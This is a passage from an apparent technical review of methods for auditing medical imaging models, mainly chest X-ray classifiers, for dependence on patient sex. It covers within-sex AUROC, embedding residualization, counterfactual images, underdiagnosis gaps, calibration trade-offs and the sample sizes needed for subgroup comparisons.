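### AUROC within each sex

The simplest test needs only the model's scores, the true diagnoses and the sex column. An auditor should always report the AUROC within each sex next to the overall AUROC, because the sex-only rule has an AUROC of 0.70 overall but only 0.50 within each sex.

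Within-sex AUROC measures how well a model detects disease when sex cannot help distinguish patients, but not whether sex affects the scores. Suppose a sign appears in the scans of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, regardless of sex. The table compares four ways of ranking patients. The last column uses a test group in which half the men and half the women are sick.

| How the model ranks patients | AUROC in the example cohort | Within each sex | In the balanced test group |
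|---|---|---|---|
| By sex only | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By the sign only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| By the sign, with men first among equals | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All men above all women, then by the sign | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The bottom three models give identical results within each sex, but the last one ranks a healthy man without the sign above a sick woman who has it. Testing on the balanced group reveals this problem, but it doesn't reveal that the third model uses sex to break ties. Real scores rarely tie, so a real model that adjusts for sex would usually have a slightly lower AUROC on the balanced group.

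In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this kind of fault into a chest X-ray classifier for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. They added a fixed amount to the log-odds of disease for every woman. An offset of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but the women's ranking by predicted risk stays the same, so the within-sex AUROC cannot change. The ordinary prediction loss also barely changed with an offset of 1, from 0.444 to 0.443, even though the test patients were balanced by sex and disease. It rose to 0.502 with an offset of 2.

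Comparing the scores of men and women who have the same diagnosis can reveal such an offset. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) formalizes this comparison as the partial confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the confounder (here, sex) given the true diagnosis. The null hypothesis of the related full confounder test is that the confounder entirely drives the model, as *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* explains. With enough patients, the model that puts all men above all women would fail the partial test, but the full test would show that it also detects disease. Failing the partial test does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a sound model will also give sick men higher scores than sick women if the men in the dataset have more advanced disease.

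### Subtracting sex from the embedding

Residualization removes an attribute from the embedding and checks whether the diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this in four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts every number in the embedding from the attribute.
2. Subtract the prediction from each patient's embedding. With $x$ for the embedding and $\hat{x}(a)$ for what the regression predicts from attribute $a$, the new embedding is $\tilde{x}=x-\hat{x}(a)$.
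3. Retrain the diagnostic classifier on the new embeddings.
4. Subtract the new AUROC from the old one. The difference is the measure of dependence.

For sex, the prediction is almost exactly the average embedding of all patients of that sex. After the subtraction, men and women have the same average embedding, so a linear probe can no longer recover sex from the embeddings.

The study used 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR. It covered 24 attributes: sex, age, race, body mass index and 20 illnesses from the patients' hospital records. Combining these with 10 chest findings and six frozen models gave 1,440 combinations. Two of the six models, CLIP and BiomedCLIP, are contrastive image-text models. The table shows some of the results, averaged over models and findings. The odds ratios are converted from the average size of the log odds ratio, so they ignore the direction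 of the association.

| Attribute | AUROC of a linear probe | Typical odds ratio with the findings | Drop in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.775 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Age | Not comparable (R² of 0.56) | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 1.10 | Below 0.001 |

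The embeddings encoded sex more strongly than any other attribute, but sex ranked 21st of 24 for how much the diagnosis depended on it. Heart failure was encoded less strongly but ranked first. The size of the log odds ratio between attribute and finding explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence. Among attributes with two values, adding encoding strength explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The rankings were almost identical across all six models, although six models are too few to rule out small differences.

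This makes sense, because a classifier gains little from a feature that doesn't predict the finding. So a near-zero drop for chest findings that are almost equally common in men and women does not show that diagnosis would be independent of sex for a disease that is much more common in one sex. The typical odds ratio between sex and these findings was 1.1, compared with 5.4 in the example cohort. The study found that the drop grew by 0.029 for each unit of log odds ratio, which would make it about 0.05 larger at an odds ratio of 5.4 than with no association. This is a rough extrapolation, since the slope did not carry over to four of the ten findings.

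### Gaps that remain after removal

Kim and colleagues also checked whether removing attributes makes performance more equal between the sexes and between age groups. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 but left the differences between groups unchanged on average.

Race showed even more clearly that a model's accuracy can differ between groups even when its diagnoses depend little on the group attribute. Across nine models, including CheXzero, the average AUROC was 0.069 higher for the best of four racial groups than for the worst, but removing race from the embeddings lowered AUROC by only 0.0015. In the six main models, removing race changed the gap between groups from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well widened it to 0.079.

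The study attributes the remaining gap to differences between the groups in how common the findings are and how they look. Some of the gap is probably noise, because the best and worst of four groups would differ by chance even if the groups were truly the same, and the four groups' average AUROCs were close, between 0.752 and 0.767. Either way, subtracting race did not close the gap, which is a reason for caution about using erasure as a remedy.

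### What a small drop leaves open

The subtraction removes only information that a linear method can detect. Afterwards, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear removal method. The diagnosis again depended least on sex and race, at about a fifth of the value for heart failure. The order of the attributes stayed the same, but the dependence on sex was no longer practically zero.

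The test also retrains the classifier, so it measures how much worse a new classifier does without information about sex, not how much weight the old one gave to sex. If a hospital already uses a classifier that adds an offset for women, retraining replaces that classifier and may hide the fault. Zero-shot diagnosis requires no retraining because the phrases fix the weights, so the auditor can rescore the altered embeddings with the same phrases and see which diagnoses change.

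Finally, all these models were frozen, but hospitals often use models that have had further training. *Shortcut or Overlap?* shows that further training can strengthen the correlation between a model's score for glaucoma, an eye disease, and the patient's age. When a retinal model was trained further on a small dataset in which the healthy patients were younger, its AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset in which glaucoma was less strongly linked to age, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. An auditor should therefore test the model again after any further training.

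### When a drop does not mean a shortcut

A large drop is also ambiguous. Heart failure causes fluid in and around the lungs and often comes with an enlarged heart, and the ten findings include all of these. Subtracting heart failure from the embedding therefore removes part of what the classifier is supposed to detect. Kim and colleagues call their measure associational because a drop may come from image features that merely accompany the attribute.

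Sex can produce the same confusion. Suppose an embedding for the example cohort contains only the sign from the first table, recorded as 1 or 0, and nothing about anatomy. Because more of the men are ill, 62% of the men have the sign but only 38% of the women. The subtraction takes 0.62 from every man's number and 0.38 from every woman's. A man with the sign now has 0.38 and a woman with it has 0.62, so women now score higher than men with the same finding. The AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.74, although the original classifier had no information about sex beyond what the sign implied.

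Matching avoids this problem. The auditor pairs each sick man with a healthy man and each sick woman with a healthy woman, which gives 600 pairs in the example cohort, 300 of each sex. Half the men and half the women in the matched sample are ill, so 50% of each sex have the sign. Subtracting the averages no longer changes the ranking, so the false drop disappears.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* turns this idea into a test for age and sex together. It pairs each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. It then retrains the classifier on the pairs, erases age and sex from the embeddings and measures the loss in AUROC. Erasing any two directions can lower AUROC, so the test subtracts the average loss from erasing age and sex after shuffling their values among patients. It repeats the procedure with 20 random pairings. If the loss disappears in matched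 patients, the classifier was using the link between demographics and diagnosis in the dataset. If the loss persists, the disease itself changes the image in a way that resembles the effect of age or sex, which the paper calls an overlap.

Sex mattered for detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays in a test of three models trained on images alone. Before matching, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC by 0.016 to 0.026. With pairs matched only on age, a loss of 0.002 to 0.008 remained beyond the shuffled baseline. Matching on sex as well brought this remaining loss to within 0.001 of zero. An auditor who had matched only on age would have mistaken a dependence on sex for biology. The result is compatible with the near-zero average that Kim and colleagues found across ten findings in a different set of patients, but it shows that an average can hide a finding for which sex matters.

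The matched test has limited precision. In runs with a planted pure age shortcut, it wrongly reported an overlap in 3 of 6 runs with one of two models, with false losses of up to 0.005. It also underestimates real overlaps. In one check on chest X-rays, a planted overlap produced an AUROC loss of 0.075 among all patients but only 0.024 in the matched comparison, because the retrained classifier could recover much of the lost signal from other numbers in the embedding.

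"Shortcut" also has a broad meaning here, because matching removes every difference in disease rates between the sexes, whether it comes from recruitment or biology. A model that correctly uses a disease's higher prevalence in men would get the same result as one that has learned a quirk of the dataset. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to go back to the reasons recorded before testing.

### Making the model encode more or less of the attribute

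Brown and colleagues propose shortcut testing, which checks whether a model's errors become more equal across groups when the model encodes less of an attribute. The method adds a second output to the diagnostic network to predict the attribute, and trains both outputs together. Training adjusts the layers they share to reduce the errors of both outputs. Multiplying the second output's adjustments to these layers by a larger positive number makes the layers encode the attribute more strongly, while a negative number reverses the adjustments and weakens the encoding.

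The researchers used 25 multipliers with five random starts each, which gave 125 models per experiment. For each model, they measured how well a linear predictor could read the attribute from the shared layers and how much the error rates varied with the attribute. They calculated the rank correlation between these two measures. In the table, a positive correlation means that models that encode more of the attribute tend to be less fair.

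| Condition and attribute | Average age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation of encoding with unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | 0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | Close to zero | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |
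| Enlarged heart and race | Not applicable | 0.47 | Below 0.001 |

The effusion results are the best evidence that the method works, because the correlation rose when the researchers strengthened the link with age and disappeared when they removed it. The results also show again that how well a model encodes age is a poor guide by itself to how much its error rate depends on age. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on biased data.

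The acne result is less clear than Brown and colleagues suggest when they conclude that a shortcut does not explain the model's unfairness. The correlation of 0.18 is nearly as large as the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, but the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. It would be safer to conclude only that the test did not detect a shortcut for acne.

The method requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model many times. It works only if the multipliers produce models that vary widely in how strongly they encode sex, and small patient groups can make the fairness measure too noisy. It detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. It can also miss a dependence on sex that leaves error rates equal between the sexes, because it tracks fairness rather than individual diagnoses. Brown and colleagues tested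 it on age and race in ordinary image classifiers, so its performance for sex in contrastive models is unknown.

### Changing who is ill in the training data

A more direct experiment is to change the link between sex and disease in the training data and see how the model changes. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) did this for peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. The study used photoacoustic images of the calf muscles of 147 people, which a computer constructs from the sound that tissue gives off when it absorbs pulses of light. The model was an ordinary image classifier trained on diagnostic labels, with no text and no contrastive training.

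Every training set had 48 people, half of them men and half of them ill. Only the distribution of the disease between the sexes varied:

| Sick men per sick woman | Sick men | Healthy men | Sick women | Healthy women | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| No sick women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | Infinite |

The example cohort, with an odds ratio of 5.4, falls between the second and third rows. In the last row, sex and diagnosis coincide, so a network that learned only to recognize men would make no mistakes in training.

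Networks trained on the extremely imbalanced set had an AUROC 0.21 lower on balanced test patients than on test patients with the same imbalance. Networks trained on balanced data performed consistently on all test sets. Greater imbalance in training also generally led to more missed disease in women relative to men. Because the researchers controlled the imbalance, these results are stronger evidence about cause than a correlation in a finished model.

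The study is small, however. On balanced data, the networks could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.75 and the disease with 0.79, but the 95% intervals ran from 0.52 to 0.94 and from 0.60 to 0.94. The researchers did not control for age or other illnesses, and the largest drop came from a training set more extreme than most real ones. (Other researchers have run similar imbalance experiments on brain MRI.)

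Knopp and colleagues also looked for features shared between the disease and sex networks. They froze the disease network and retrained only its last layer to predict sex, which gave an AUROC of 0.74. Doing the same with the sex network to predict disease gave 0.70. They interpret this as a sign that the two tasks share some features. But both networks started from the same weights, trained on everyday photographs, so general-purpose features may explain part of the result. A comparison of two typical disease networks is more informative. In a two-dimensional summary of their internal features, the distance between men and women was 2.1 after balanced training and 6.2 after the most extreme imbalance. The distance between sick and healthy people hardly changed, at 4.1 and 3.8.

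An auditor who cannot retrain a model can still use the testing half of this design. In the example cohort, the auditor can draw 300 patients from each combination of sex and diagnosis and compare the AUROC in this balanced group with the AUROC in the full cohort. The AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.65 for the model that ranks all men above all women, but stay at 0.80 for the model that uses only the sign.

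### Changing the patient's sex in the image

Another approach is to keep the model and change the scan. The chest-drain test compared X-rays with and without a suspected shortcut, but it had to use different patients for each. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues instead used an image generator to make 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, showing each sex at eight ages from 20 to 90. They then counted how often the diagnosis of pleural effusion differed from the one for the original image, which can be done without diagnostic labels.

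In an experiment that trained the classifier on one X-ray collection and tested it on another, even the ordinary classifier's diagnosis changed in 14.3% of the altered images. The figure rose to 18.8% with an offset of 1 for women and to 24.3% with an offset of 2. The test therefore responds to the kind of fault that within-sex AUROC does not detect.

The test was much less sensitive to a shortcut that the classifier had learned from data. The researchers also trained classifiers after discarding most of the sick men and healthy women. When they discarded 95% of each group, only 15.8% of diagnoses changed. Either the classifier had learned little from this extreme imbalance, or the generated images did not change the features it used.

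The 14.3% for the ordinary classifier is also hard to interpret because it combines changes of age with changes of sex, and some of the differences may come from flaws in the generated images. It is difficult to change the apparent sex of the patient in an X-ray without altering any sign of disease, and the researchers recommend validating the generator. For now, the method is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a single model depends on sex.

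### Why an explanation in words can miss sex

Contrastive models seem to offer an easier test, because their images and words share one embedding space. One existing method trains a linear classifier on image embeddings and then tries to rebuild its weights from the embeddings of chosen words. If $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $v_k$ for the embedding of word $k$, the method looks for numbers $c_k$ such that

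$$w\approx\sum_k c_k v_k$$

A large positive $c_k$ suggests that word $k$ describes something the classifier associates with disease. If the classifier treats being male as a sign of disease, "male" should have a positive $c_k$.

Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, tested this by planting biases in the images. They used CLIP and UniMedCLIP, a medical model, to detect an enlarged heart in a set drawn from 1,000 chest X-rays. When they blurred only the sick patients' images or only the healthy patients' images, the weight of "blurred" increased in CLIP but barely in UniMedCLIP. When they brightened one group's images, the weights of the words for brightness changed in both models.

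They then created a sex imbalance by increasing the number of sick men and reducing the number of healthy women or men available to balance them, in steps of 5%, 15% and 25%.

The paper's main text describes removing healthy men, but its appendix describes removing healthy women. The weights of "male" and "female" barely changed, although the weight of "male" should have grown with the imbalance. "Female" had a higher weight than "male" in both models.

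The likely reason is that the words "male" and "female" do not match the way the image embeddings encode sex. The method can express the classifier's weights only in terms of the words it has. If men's and women's scans differ in a direction that neither word points to, the classifier can use that direction without either word getting a large number. Bertolini and colleagues found some support for this. The images the method selected as most typical of each word matched the patients' recorded sex poorly. CLIP's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that matter most for a given word, were also nearly the same for "male" and "female".

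They also found that both models scored the X-rays as more similar to "male" than to "female" overall. This is weaker evidence, because even if every image scored higher for "male" by the same amount, the model could still rank men's X-rays as more male than women's. The mismatch does not affect every contrastive model. CheXzero predicted sex well from full phrases, so a different model or fuller wording might have given a better result.

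Another possible explanation, which Bertolini and colleagues acknowledge, is that the classifiers did not use sex at all. The planted imbalance was moderate, and the word-based method alone cannot show whether the classifiers used sex. An auditor can test this without words by taking the difference between the average image embeddings of men and women with the same diagnosis and multiplying it by the classifier's weights. The result is the difference between the average log-odds that the classifier assigns to the two sexes.

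## Comparing diagnostic errors between groups

Whether a model's reliance on sex harms patients depends on the diagnostic errors it causes. In screening, the most serious error is usually underdiagnosis, or calling an ill patient healthy, because it can delay treatment. For a model that looks for a disease, the underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with that disease whom it misses, or 1 minus its sensitivity. For a model that predicts the label "no finding", it is the share of ill patients who get that label. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the model flags a healthy patient as ill.

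A model is calibrated if its scores match how often patients are ill, so that 70% of the patients with a score of 0.7 are ill, for example. An auditor should check missed diagnoses, false alarms and calibration separately for men and women. AUROC can't replace these checks because it ignores the cut-off. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, GPT-5.4 had the best overall discrimination of the models tested, yet its yes-or-no answers were extremely conservative.

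### Equal AUROC, unequal missed diagnoses

Suppose each scan in the example cohort shows a clear sign of disease, a faint sign or none. Among ill patients of either sex, 60% have a clear sign, 30% a faint one and 10% none. Among healthy patients, the shares are reversed. The disease therefore looks the same in men and women. The model recognizes the patient's sex and gives everyone the correct probability of disease for this cohort:

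| Sign | Score for men | Ill men | Healthy men | Score for women | Ill women | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.93 | 420 | 30 | 0.72 | 180 | 70 |
| Faint | 0.70 | 210 | 90 | 0.30 | 90 | 210 |
| None | 0.28 | 70 | 180 | 0.07 | 30 | 420 |

Within each sex, the AUROC is 0.825. In pairs of one ill and one healthy patient of the same sex, the ill patient has the stronger sign 72% of the time and the two tie 21% of the time, with each tie counted as half. But at a shared cut-off of 0.5, the model flags men with a faint sign and not women with the same sign. It misses 70 of 700 ill men (10%) and 120 of 300 ill women (40%), and it wrongly flags 40% of healthy men and 10% of healthy women.

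A model that did not use sex would give scores of 0.86, 0.50 and 0.14 for the three signs. Its error rates would be the same for both sexes at any cut-off, but a score of 0.50 would mean a 70% chance of disease for a man and 30% for a woman. Although its scores would be perfectly calibrated for the cohort as a whole, within either sex they would differ from the actual chance of disease by 13 percentage points on average.

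Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, derive the same conflict in general form. If a disease looks the same in two groups but is more common in one, the best model that ignores group membership has equal error rates across the groups, and the best model that uses it is calibrated within each group, but neither model has both properties. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports the conflict in trained models. For "no finding" on chest X-rays, models with a smaller error gap between the sexes tended to have a larger gap in calibration error (correlation −0.73).

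The size of an error gap also depends heavily on the cut-off. The model in the example gives these results:

| Shared cut-off | Ill men missed | Ill women missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.29 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| 0.71 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 100% | 60 |

The gap jumps because there are only three signs, and with continuous scores it would change gradually. Still, anyone who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can make the gap look much larger or smaller, so the auditor should set the cut-off on separate validation patients before testing. One common choice is the cut-off that maximizes Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity (the share of healthy patients the model classifies as healthy) minus 1. Another is the cut-off that gives a fixed false-positive rate, which Glocker and colleagues set at 20% for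 the whole population.

### Intervals and combined groups

Every error rate needs an interval. For a share $p$ of $n$ patients, the 95% Wilson interval, with $z=1.96$, is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

At a cut-off of 0.5, the model misses 10% of ill men (Wilson interval 8.0% to 12.4%) and 40% of ill women (34.6% to 45.6%). The Wilson interval also gives sensible results for small groups. If a model misses none of 20 ill patients, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%, while the simpler textbook interval has zero width.

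Auditors who combine attributes, for instance to look at Black women separately from Black men and White women, often end up with small groups. Combining attributes is useful because errors can concentrate in such a group, but it requires more comparisons. Two sexes and four racial groups make eight combinations, and comparing three measures in each takes 24 tests. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, there would be a 71% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the other patients and uses the Bonferroni correction, which here would require a p-value below 0.05/24, or about 0.002.

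### CheXzero and the radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a contrastive model's underdiagnosis with that of radiologists in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They mainly tested CheXzero's zero-shot diagnoses and set the cut-offs by Youden's J on validation data. The chest X-rays came from five collections:

| Collection | Place | Images | Patients | Source of the diagnostic labels |
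|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 61,927 | Software that reads reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | 64,925 | Radiologists for the 666 test images |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | Software that reads reports |
| PadChest | Alicante | 160,736 | 67,590 | Physicians for 39,053 images, software for the rest |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 5,323 | 5,323 | Radiologists |

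On the 666 CheXpert test images, CheXzero detected disease about as well as, or better than, three board-certified radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But for all three findings, its underdiagnosis rates differed more than the radiologists' did between women and men, between Black and White patients and, especially, between Black women and White men. CheXzero also showed more underdiagnosis bias than radiologists on VinDr.

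This is evidence that a model can match experts overall and still miss diagnoses less evenly across groups than they do, but the size of the difference is uncertain. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the p-values are 10⁻¹³¹ for sex, 10⁻⁹² for race and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the two combined, which are implausibly small for 666 images. They probably come from comparing 1,000 resampled gaps for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists, and more resampling would shrink them further. The comparison also tests the model at only one cut-off, while the radiologists used their own thresholds, and another cut-off might have given the model a smaller gap.

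Yang and colleagues used the "no finding" label to compare CheXzero's underdiagnosis rates between groups in MIMIC-CXR. The rates were higher for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and higher still for Black women. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than above 80. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the group sizes suggest that the analysis included its training images. Similar gaps appeared in CheXpert, the NIH collection and VinDr, so this overlap is unlikely to fully explain them. Another image-text model, KAD, gave similar results.

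In PadChest, the researchers examined 48 findings that each had more than 100 cases and an AUROC of at least 0.7. The underdiagnosis gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them. It was largest for multiple nodules, at 24.1 points, with a reported interval of 22.5 to 26.0. But that finding had only 102 cases. If half were women, the 95% margin would be 12 to 19 points in each direction, rather than the roughly 2 points the reported interval implies. Chance also inflates the count of 31. If a model missed 30% of cases in both sexes, a finding present in 51 men and 51 women would show a gap above 5 points 58% of the time by chance. Age gaps were larger, exceeding 20 points for 45 findings.

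In the final comparison, the radiologists judged sex, age and race from 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced for all three attributes. Each radiologist had more than 10 years of experience and worked alone. A linear probe on the model's frozen network predicted the same attributes.

| Attribute | AUROC from CheXzero (reported interval) | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Female sex | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | Lower, but relatively high |
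| Age 18 to 40 | 0.94 (0.93–0.94) | Much lower |
| Black | 0.78 (0.77–0.78) | Barely better than guessing |
| Black and female | 0.83 (0.82–0.83) | Lower |

These intervals also look too narrow. If a quarter of the 480 images were of Black patients, the interval around 0.78 should be roughly 0.73 to 0.83. That whole range is far above chance, so the conclusion that the model encodes race still holds.

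### From encoding to underdiagnosis

Yang and colleagues suggest that this encoding might drive the underdiagnosis. Their study can't establish that, because they didn't change how much CheXzero encodes and then measure the errors again. The radiologists are a partial counterexample, since they could tell men from women fairly well but had a smaller underdiagnosis gap between the sexes than CheXzero did.

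*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* provides the best evidence that stronger encoding of an attribute goes with larger error gaps between groups. It compared many label-trained chest X-ray classifiers with different training settings, and those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and error gap was 0.82 for age when predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race when predicting effusion, and 0.59 for sex when predicting pneumothorax. Encoding of sex accounts for about a third of the variation in the pneumothorax gap.

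However, a training setting that strengthens encoding may also change the errors in some other way. The link between encoding and errors also does not hold everywhere. It disappeared in Brown and colleagues' balanced data, Kim and colleagues found that removing race barely changed the racial gap, and Sourget and colleagues found only modest sex gaps despite strong encoding. Encoding is therefore most likely to contribute to underdiagnosis when the attribute is correlated with the disease in the training data.

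### Other causes of an error gap

Different disease rates can produce a gap, as in the example cohort, where women had more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues found the same inverse pattern across groups, along with significant differences in disease rates. The pattern suggests a shifted operating point rather than just a poorer ability to detect disease in some groups. The encoding of sex may still contribute to the gap. If the disease looks the same in both sexes, different rates create a gap only in a model that uses sex or something correlated with it.

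Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) wrote *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* in reply to an earlier study of underdiagnosis in chest X-ray classifiers. They argue that using one threshold for groups with very different rates of "no finding" will produce unequal error rates. In CheXpert, for example, 9% of Black women over 40 have no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40.

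Glocker and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers trained with diagnostic labels. At a shared cut-off, their MIMIC-CXR model gave the "no finding" label to 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients, although the AUROC was 0.85 for both groups. After they resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the figures were 21% and 20%. For pleural effusion, however, the model's sensitivity remained 5 points lower for Black patients. The composition of the test set therefore explained most of the first gap but little of the second. They didn't balance the sexes when resampling, so their results don't show what causes sex gaps.

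A disease may also look different in men and women. Suppose 60% of ill men but only 40% of ill women have a clear sign, perhaps because the women are scanned earlier in the disease. A model that flags only clear signs, without using sex, will miss 40% of the ill men and 60% of the ill women. This gap harms the women, but removing sex from the embedding wouldn't help them because the model isn't using sex as a shortcut.

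Label errors can make an accurate model look worse than one that repeats the errors. If doctors recorded 60 of the 300 ill women in the example cohort as healthy, a model that finds all 300 would be counted as having 60 false alarms, while a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that randomly splitting one dataset leaves the same kinds of errors in the training and test patients, so the test can't show that a model has learned them. Labels can be quite noisy. The software that labelled CheXpert reached an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when checked against radiologists.

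The study by Yang and colleagues can exclude few of these causes:

| Possible cause | Can the study exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Different disease rates | No; rates differed significantly between groups |
| Different disease appearance | No; the study did not match patients by severity or type of disease |
| Label errors | Partly; radiologists labelled VinDr and the CheXpert test images, but could share blind spots |
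| Few patients | For men and women in MIMIC-CXR, yes; for rare findings in PadChest, no |
| Choice of threshold | No; validation data fixed the cut-off, but the gaps could differ at another one |

Equal error rates are just as hard to interpret as unequal ones. At a cut-off of 0.71, the model in the example has the same error rates for men and women, though every score depends on sex. Using a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy men and women wouldn't change this, because the error rates within each group don't depend on the group's size.

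A balanced test can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut other than sex. Suppose a model detects 90% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain and 50% in those without one. If half the ill men and half the ill women in the test have drains, the model's sensitivity is 70% for both sexes. In a hospital where 80% of ill men and 40% of ill women have drains, its sensitivity would be 82% for men and 66% for women.

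### How many ill patients a comparison needs

Only ill patients count towards sensitivity. As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out, the precision of the comparison therefore depends on the number of ill patients in the smaller group, not on its total size. With equal numbers of ill men and women, the number needed of each sex is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

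Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For sensitivities of 80% and 75%, the calculation is

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.1875)}{0.0025}\approx 1{,}090$$

So the smallest group that can reliably reveal this 5-point difference has about 1,100 ill patients. The number depends on the sensitivities:

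| Sensitivities compared | Ill patients needed per sex | All patients per sex if 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 430 | 4,300 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 6,800 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 10,900 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 15,300 |

If one group is very large, its sampling error hardly matters, and comparing 80% with 75% requires only about 590 ill patients in the smaller group. Correcting for 24 tests raises the requirement for two equal groups to about 2,100 ill patients each.

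Few test sets are that large. The one in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a pneumonia study, has 250 ill patients of each sex. If sensitivity is 80% in one sex, a test set of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points between the sexes, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Even in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which covered 45,602 women, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases.

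Many studies of commercial products don't report how errors differ between groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies in radiology and found that only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for groups defined by sex, age or race. An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. For example, if women make up 47% of the ill patients and account for all the misses, an overall sensitivity of 84% means a sensitivity of 66% for women.

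When a test is too small, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that a model is fair. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) recommend equivalence testing in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*. The auditor first decides how large a difference would be acceptable, and the model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points and a true sensitivity of 80% in both sexes, the test again needs about 1,100 ill patients of each sex to give the model an 80% chance of passing.

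The margin needs a clinical justification. Watson and colleagues demonstrate the method with a rule from US employment law that accepts ratios between 0.80 and 1.25, but they warn against using that range by default. Sensitivities of 75% and 90% have an acceptable ratio of 0.83 under this rule, even though ill patients in the first group are missed two and a half times as often (25% versus 10%).

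## What the brain-imaging studies show

In March 2025, Yang and Li introduced NeuroLIP, a contrastive model designed to diagnose brain disorders without relying on sensitive attributes. It learns from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and from a short text giving the person's diagnosis, sex and age. Software divides each brain into about 200 regions and calculates how closely the signals from each pair of regions rise and fall together. The image encoder receives the resulting table of correlations, called functional connectivity.

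### How NeuroLIP links brain regions to words

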